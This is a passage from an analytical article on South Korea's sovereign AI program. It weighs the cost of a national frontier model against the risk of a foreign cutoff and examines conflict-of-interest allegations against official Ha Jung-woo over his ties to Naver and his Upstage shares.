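Spending the 4.7 trillion won is worthwhile on average if the probability of a cutoff, multiplied by the loss that a Korean model would prevent, exceeds that amount. The break-even probability is therefore 4.7 trillion won divided by the preventable loss. For example, if a cutoff would cost Korea a hypothetical 50 trillion won, about 6 percent of the government's total budget for 2027, and a Korean model would prevent all of that loss, the break-even probability would be 9.4 percent.

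| Assumption | Loss prevented, in trillion won | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| The Korean model prevents the whole loss | 50 | 9.4% |
| A weaker Korean model prevents half | 25 | 18.8% |
| Open-weight models already prevent half, and the Korean model prevents half of the rest | 12.5 | 37.6% |

The relevant probability is the chance of a serious cutoff during the Korean model's useful life, which may be only a year or two. After that, the government would have to pay again for a newer model. Including private money in the cost raises the threshold in the first row to 32 percent, although private investors presumably expect a return.

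Other considerations favor Ha. If half the spending would be worthwhile anyway, because the chips can do other work, for instance, each threshold in the table falls by half. A government may also reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster, as homeowners do when they insure against fire. Ha's case can hold even if a cutoff is unlikely, provided that the loss would be very large and the Korean model would be good enough to prevent much of it. He has argued in general terms that the loss would be very large, but the model does not exist yet.

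### Ha's plan to end the subsidies

On September 8, at an event marking the AI strategy council's first year, Ha said that companies outside the United States and China could hardly stay in the frontier race on their own. He said the state had to support them for now, but the industry should eventually run without that support. *"정부 지원 없이 돌아가야"…하정우 부위원장이 밝힌 'K-AI 자립' 구상* (김, 2026) describes how he expects that to happen.

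Ha's plan begins with AI for All, a government program that offers the public chatbots and agents based on Korean models. The state would create the first demand, perhaps by giving people vouchers. Companies would use the resulting data, except for sensitive material, to improve their models and attract more users. Once the services were good enough for people to pay 2,000 to 3,000 won a month (about $1.50 to $2.20), the state could gradually withdraw. Ha also suggested giving more support to companies whose models people use abroad.

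Charging those prices might cover the cost of the chatbots. The ministry wants 250 billion won for AI for All in 2027, which an official said was enough for 10 million daily users. If all 10 million paid, they would bring in 240 billion to 360 billion won a year. But even at the higher price and with no running costs, collecting 4.7 trillion won would take 13 years. A company building frontier models would need to earn most of its money from businesses or overseas customers.

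As an example of overseas demand, Ha cited a model from one of the project's companies. Users around the world had processed 250 million tokens with it on OpenRouter. The portal Daum alone had used more than 50 times as many tokens with Upstage's commercial model on the same marketplace.

The plan also fits poorly with the insurance argument. Insurance can be worth having even if nobody ever uses it, but companies without subsidies can only keep making what customers buy. If customers preferred foreign models for as long as they could get them, the government would have to either subsidize Korean models indefinitely or let the capacity to build them disappear.

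### Memory chips and models for security

In his July speech, Ha said memory chips and the data held by Korean manufacturers were the country's strengths in a race led by the big technology companies. Korea leads the world in memory chips, which AI data centers need in large quantities, so it could offer them in return for access to the best models. Such a trade might cost far less than building rival models, because the chip industry already exists.

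If the bargaining cards work, though, they reduce the need for insurance. In the example above, a Korean model that prevents half the loss would be worth its cost if the probability of a cutoff were 20 percent, but not if bargaining lowered it to 10. Ha could reply that bargaining may fail. The June order gives him some support, since Korea's position in memory did not spare Samsung or SK hynix, and withholding chips in response would have hurt those same two companies. Korea would probably get more from its memory industry by negotiating guaranteed access in advance than by threatening to retaliate.

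Lim Jong-in, a former presidential cybersecurity adviser, takes a more modest position than Ha. At the October roundtable, he argued that Korea should keep developing its own models even if they struggle to compete, because it shouldn't rely entirely on foreign ones for national security, chip design and cybersecurity. He said Samsung uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic but also has its own small model, Gauss, to keep sensitive designs from leaking. He also wants affordable Korean security models for small companies and public institutions that can't afford platforms such as Palantir and CrowdStrike.

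The government has already started in this direction. In July, Bae announced plans for a cybersecurity model, which the ministry wants to build by the end of 2026 by training existing Korean models on security data. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that analysts considered the longer-term goal of a frontier model much harder because of Korea's gaps in software, computing capacity and large-scale training.

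Limiting the effort to security has advantages. The work can start from models Korea already has, and it focuses on the field where the US government has actually restricted access. It also gives the foundation model project a purpose that would remain even with the frontier program, because an agency with secrets to protect may prefer a weaker model that it controls.

Samsung's example does not fully support Lim's conclusion. A company can also keep its designs private by running a foreign open-weight model on its own servers, so confidentiality requires local control but not necessarily a Korean model. Samsung also joined Glasswing to use Mythos 5 even though it already had Gauss. A small model can keep secrets inside the company, but finding the flaws a well-equipped attacker would find may take a much stronger one. A security-only policy would also leave shipbuilders, carmakers and banks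 dependent on foreign models for most of their work, which is Ha's wider worry.

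## Ha's ties to Naver and Upstage and the charge of conflict of interest

The charge of conflict of interest concerns two of the five teams that the science ministry chose for the national foundation model project on August 4, 2025, seven weeks after Ha became presidential secretary. Naver Cloud, which led one team, belongs to the group Ha had just left after ten years. Upstage, which led the other, is a startup he had advised while at Naver, and he still held shares in it on the day of the decision.

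A conflict of interest is a situation in which a private tie could influence an official's judgement, whether or not it does. An official can also merely appear to have one, if outsiders have reason to suspect an influence that isn't there or a tie that has already ended. Favoritism is more serious, because it means the official really did use the office to give a company an advantage. The case against Ha has three premises:

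1. Ha had a private tie to the company.
2. His office could affect an award to it.
3. The company gained from the award.

If Ha had a tie to a company and his office could affect the award, he had a conflict of interest even if he behaved perfectly. To show favoritism, critics would need evidence that he acted to help the company. The company's gain is not enough, since a good company can win a fair contest.

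### Naver

Ha said in August 2024, as Yoo reported, that Naver was promoting sovereign AI as a business model and had already won contracts from countries worried about depending on the superpowers. Ten months later he was in charge of planning a national policy that matched his former employer's sales strategy. He may well have supported that strategy because he believed in it, and the policy also helps Naver's Korean rivals. But the overlap was bound to attract suspicion, particularly as Han Seong-sook, a former Naver chief executive, also joined the government, as minister for small businesses and startups. The Asia Business Daily reported in June 2025 that some observers expected certain companies to benefit from such appointments.

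Owning Naver shares while in office would tie Ha to the company more closely than having worked there. Korean law requires senior officials to sell stocks worth more than 30 million won, or put them in a blind trust, within two months of taking office. The Korea Times (2025) reported that Han Seong-sook decided to sell her Naver shares, worth 2.3 billion won. The Asia Business Daily's *Government Public Officials Ethics Committee Discloses Assets on the 26th* put Ha's assets at 2.86 billion won in his first disclosure, in September 2025. After he left office he declared about 4.395 billion won, and The Asia Business Daily's *[Occasional Asset Disclosure] Assets of 73 Senior Public Officials Revealed* lists his main assets as an apartment, deposits and securities. Neither report says whether the securities included Naver shares or options, so it is unclear whether he had a financial tie to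 Naver.

이데일리's *하정우 전 수석, 열 달 새 재산 15억 불었다…'44억 신고' 눈길* (2026) reported that Ha's assets rose by about 1.5 billion won in ten months. Only about 142 million won of that came after his previous filing. Without a breakdown, the totals don't show that Ha profited from Naver or Upstage.

The ministry picked the teams, but a presidential secretary who coordinates AI policy could have informally influenced its choice. Naver Cloud clearly gained from the decision, at least for a while, both as a competitor and as a supplier of leased GPUs.

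Naver Cloud's position weakened shortly before the first evaluation, when developers found that its model's vision encoder closely resembled one from the Qwen models of Alibaba, a Chinese company. A vision encoder turns images into data that a language model can process. The two encoders' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, had a cosine similarity of 99.51 percent. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and a score that high is hard to explain unless one encoder was the starting point for the other. Lee reports in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* that Naver Cloud admitted adapting Alibaba's open-source encoder.

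Naver said it had developed the model's core, which handles language and reasoning, entirely in-house. It compared the encoder to an optic nerve and said large technology companies commonly reuse such parts. It also said it had its own vision technology. The defense is reasonable as engineering and fits Ha's definition of AI sovereignty, which lets Korea fill gaps with help from global partners. It fits the competition less well, because the ministry had asked for models designed and trained from scratch. However, the ministry's detailed guidelines did not make clear how far teams could borrow parts such as encoders. Critics also worried that Naver would have to replace or retrain the encoder if Alibaba changed its license.

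The ministry dropped Naver Cloud in the first evaluation, whose results were due on January 15, 2026. Ha was still presidential secretary then, so the elimination is good evidence that he did not steer the competition toward his former employer.

Naver's later defeat does not show that Ha had no conflict of interest, because that depends on his ties and powers while the ministry was deciding. Naver had also held its place for five months by then. An official can try to help a company and fail, although critics have not produced evidence that Ha tried.

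### Ha's Upstage shares

Ha's tie to Upstage is harder to defend because it was financial. In a statement on May 20, 2026, the company said he had become a part-time outside adviser in 2021, working only on AI education, with Naver's formal permission. As payment, Upstage granted him 10,000 shares at their par value of 100 won each. The shares were subject to vesting, so they would become fully his only in steps. He had to stay for at least three years, and his ownership then grew over the next three, according to DigitalToday.

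| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Ha becomes an adviser to Upstage |
| June 15, 2025 | Ha takes office as presidential secretary |
| August 4, 2025 | The ministry selects Upstage's team |
| August 11, 2025 | Ha returns 4,444 unvested shares at 100 won each |
| April 28, 2026 | The president accepts Ha's resignation |
| May 20, 2026 | Upstage publishes its account |

The unvested shares went to Kim Sung-hoon, Upstage's chief executive and largest shareholder. Ha put his 5,556 vested shares into a blind trust, in which a trustee manages or sells an official's shares without the official's direction.

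The return on August 11 fell within the two months the law allows, but the ministry chose Upstage during that period, while Ha still had a stake in the company. The lawyer Ryu Je-hwa based his claim of a possible conflict of interest on this sequence. It is the strongest point against Ha, and meeting the deadline does not answer it, because the deadline only limits how long an official may keep such a stake. Ha could have dealt with the problem by formally recusing himself from anything that affected Upstage. Neither his replies during the campaign nor the government's later denial, as reported, mentions a recusal.

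A blind trust also only partly resolves a conflict of interest. Ha knew that the trust had received Upstage shares, and he stood to gain if the company did well until the trustee sold them. The amounts were large enough to matter. DigitalToday reported that in August 2025 common shares traded over the counter at about 70,000 won, while newly issued preferred shares were priced at 293,956 won. The lower price is probably the better guide, because preferred shares usually carry extra rights.

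| Ha's shares | At 100 won | At 70,000 won | At 293,956 won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,444 returned | 444,400 won | 311 million won | 1.31 billion won |
| 5,556 in the blind trust | 555,600 won | 389 million won | 1.63 billion won |

These figures are far below the 10 billion won mentioned in the campaign. Han Dong-hoon, Ha's main opponent, cited reports of Upstage stock worth about that much, and 이데일리's *하정우 논란 다시 보니…‘7명 스타트업’ 시절 일을 현재 잣대로 재단했나* (2026) lists a remark about giving up 10 billion won among the disputes over Ha. At the August 2025 prices, all 10,000 shares were worth at most 2.9 billion won. The larger figure must include other assets or be based on a much higher share price.

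### Whether Ha "parked" the shares

*Upstage IPO faces scrutiny after Han Dong-hoon's election victory* (Jun, 2026) reports a more serious accusation from Hong Jong-ki, a lawyer close to Han. Hong pointed out that Ha had given up valuable shares for almost nothing, and said this could raise reasonable suspicions that they "were temporarily parked and could be reclaimed after Ha leaves public office." Parking shares means letting someone else hold them under a hidden agreement to give them back. If Ha had made such an agreement, he would have kept a financial interest in Upstage while appearing to have given it up.

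Upstage replied that the return was automatic. Its shareholder agreement required Ha to give back unvested shares to the largest shareholder at par value, and the company could use them only to recruit and pay staff. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Upstage*, the company also argued that startups very often pay early advisers in shares that vest over time.

The low price is weak evidence of parking. Under an ordinary vesting agreement, someone who leaves early sells unvested shares back for roughly what they paid, however much the company has grown. Ha would have received 100 won a share with or without a secret deal. Hong's suspicion therefore depends on a side agreement, and he did not produce one.

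Upstage's reply is also incomplete. A rule reserving the shares for recruiting and paying staff would stop Kim from keeping them, but might not stop Upstage from granting them to Ha again if he joined the company after leaving government. The full contract and a record of who received the 4,444 shares would be better evidence than the company's summary.

The contract could also explain the split. Ha kept 5,556 of 10,000 shares, or five-ninths, which looks like the result of a formula. If he earned the shares evenly over six years, he would have reached five-ninths after 40 months. But 40 months from any date in 2021 ends before he took office, so the agreement must have used a later starting date or a different formula. The published account does not include this detail, but the omission is not a sign of wrongdoing.

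### Ha's answers during the campaign

Ha first responded by attacking his accusers. In a social media post on May 19, 2026, he called them "political prosecutors" who dig into their opponents' lives by any means. Han had been a prominent prosecutor before he became justice minister under President Yoon Suk Yeol. *Ha Jung-woo Takes Aim at Han Dong-hoon* (Ahn, 2026) reports that Ha also said Han's camp had no interest in the district's future. Hong's closeness to Han is a reason to check Hong's claims carefully, but it doesn't explain what happened to the shares.

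Ha's campaign replied more specifically that nobody had followed the legal duties of public office more strictly than Ha, and that the accusers did not understand how startups use shares and options. It threatened legal action if the claims continued. The point about startups is a fair answer to Hong, but it does not address the seven weeks in office when Ha held Upstage shares while the ministry was choosing the teams.

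In a televised debate on May 28, Han asked whether Naver had approved Ha's holding of shares in a competitor. Ha said he had permission from the internal head of his organization. Han then asked whether Ha would profit only if Naver failed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ha Jungwoo Raises 'Pseudo-Campaign Office Allegations'*. That was an exaggeration, because two AI companies can both grow in an expanding market. But an executive who holds shares in a rival does have divided loyalties, so Naver's permission matters. Upstage's statement mentions permission for the advisory work, but Han had asked about the shares. A written approval from Naver would show whether the permission covered both.

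Naver could decide whether Ha, as its executive, was allowed to advise Upstage, but it had no authority to approve his interests as a presidential secretary. Proof of Naver's permission would therefore not resolve the 2025 conflict of interest.

이데일리's article, which is sympathetic to Ha, asks whether critics were judging events from Upstage's days as a seven-person startup by today's standards. This is a good defense of his decision to accept the shares, because in 2021 he could hardly have known that he would enter government and that the company would apply for this project. But he knew both by August 2025, so it does little to justify keeping the shares until then.

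### Whether Ha's office helped Upstage

An investment banker told Jun that Upstage's place in the project was one of the main supports for its trillion-won valuation. Upstage was preparing to go public and had appointed its lead underwriters in December 2025, so official recognition was valuable to it even apart from the chips.

Upstage's later performance makes the ministry's decision look less suspicious, though it doesn't prove that the choice was fair. Shortly before the first evaluation, a critic accused Upstage of copying a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage showed its training logs and saved versions of the model at a public session on January 2, 2026, and the accuser later apologized, as Lee reports. Upstage then passed both evaluations, the second in August 2026, when Ha held no public office. A weak team chosen through favoritism would probably have struggled to get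 that far.

Upstage later received state-backed investment. Han called it "a serious conflict of interest" that the company had won both a place in the project and money from the National Growth Fund while Ha was presidential secretary. The government set up the fund to invest in strategic industries, and it is linked to the Financial Services Commission, the country's financial regulator. Jun attributes the whole 560 billion won investment to the fund. According to Pressian, however, the opposition lawmaker Cho Bae-sook later said that 130 billion won, less than a quarter of the total, came from the fund and 430 billion won from private investors. Private investors risked their own money, which is some evidence that Upstage deserved the investment, although the state's backing may have helped to attract them.

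Han's account of the timing may also need a qualification. In early May 2026, days after Ha resigned, the Korea Times still described the investment as one the government was going to make. Officials had probably done much of the preparation while Ha was in office, so the difference in timing does not refute the complaint.

The fund's approval also does not show that its reviewers examined Upstage closely. At a parliamentary audit on October 8, 2026, Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party said that the fund's review committee had approved all 30 proposals it received, and that some members had direct interests in companies seeking investment. Lee Eog-weon, the chairman of the Financial Services Commission, answered that the fund had review procedures and safeguards against conflicts of interest, and promised to take more care, as NewsWay reported. Park was criticizing the fund, not Ha. If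 the committee approved everything, Upstage did not need a special favor to be approved, but the approval is also weak evidence of the company's quality.

### The accusation in the National Assembly

Cho, also of the People Power Party, raised the matter in the Assembly's budget committee on November 10, 2026. She cited Ha's advisory work and his 10,000 shares, and noted that the ministry had selected Upstage after he became involved in AI policy but had dropped Naver. She warned that the affair could become "a second Daejang-dong", a reference to a property development scandal.

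Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung replied that one person's influence could not decide such a selection. He said that experts had evaluated the companies, that the ministry had chosen fairly and that Ha had no influence at all. He also cited Korea's recognition as one of the world's top three in AI.

Cho's argument from Naver's defeat is not very convincing. Upstage and Naver Cloud both won places in August 2025, so the ministry did not initially prefer one to the other. Naver Cloud lost its place months later, after admitting that it had used a Chinese encoder. Cho could reply that Ha had a motive to favor Upstage, since he held shares in it and perhaps had no remaining financial interest in Naver, but she offered no evidence that he had acted on that motive.

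Ryu's denial is some evidence because his ministry ran the selection and he was answering in parliament, but running the selection also gave him an interest in defending it. Expert scoring limits an official's influence at the final stage, but officials can also influence a competition earlier, through the criteria or the choice of experts. Records of contacts between Ha's office and the ministry in the summer of 2025 would be better evidence than a general denial.

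Jun's article in June and Pressian's in November report accusations and denials but mention no investigation, though there may have been one, and no ruling for or against Ha. The known dates support the claim that he had a conflict of interest over Upstage if his office could influence the choice, as its coordinating role suggests. The claims of favoritism and parking remain allegations.

### Ha's return to government

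Ha also drew "revolving door" criticism when he was appointed vice chairman four months after resigning to run for parliament. On August 31, 2026, he promised to overcome the criticism through results and said his experience in Busan would help him make AI policy, according to 이데일리.

Ha can reasonably point to results in reply to people who think he got the job as a consolation prize. But results don't settle the complaint about private interests, because a successful policy may still benefit a company in which an official has a stake. To address that complaint, Ha would need to say whether he takes part in decisions that affect Upstage and whether the trustee has sold the 5,556 Upstage shares.

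The question matters more now than when he was out of office, because Upstage is still in the competition and Ha's council is to help the ministry improve the next evaluation. If he still has an interest in Upstage, he could have a conflict over the competition's rules even without seeing any scores.
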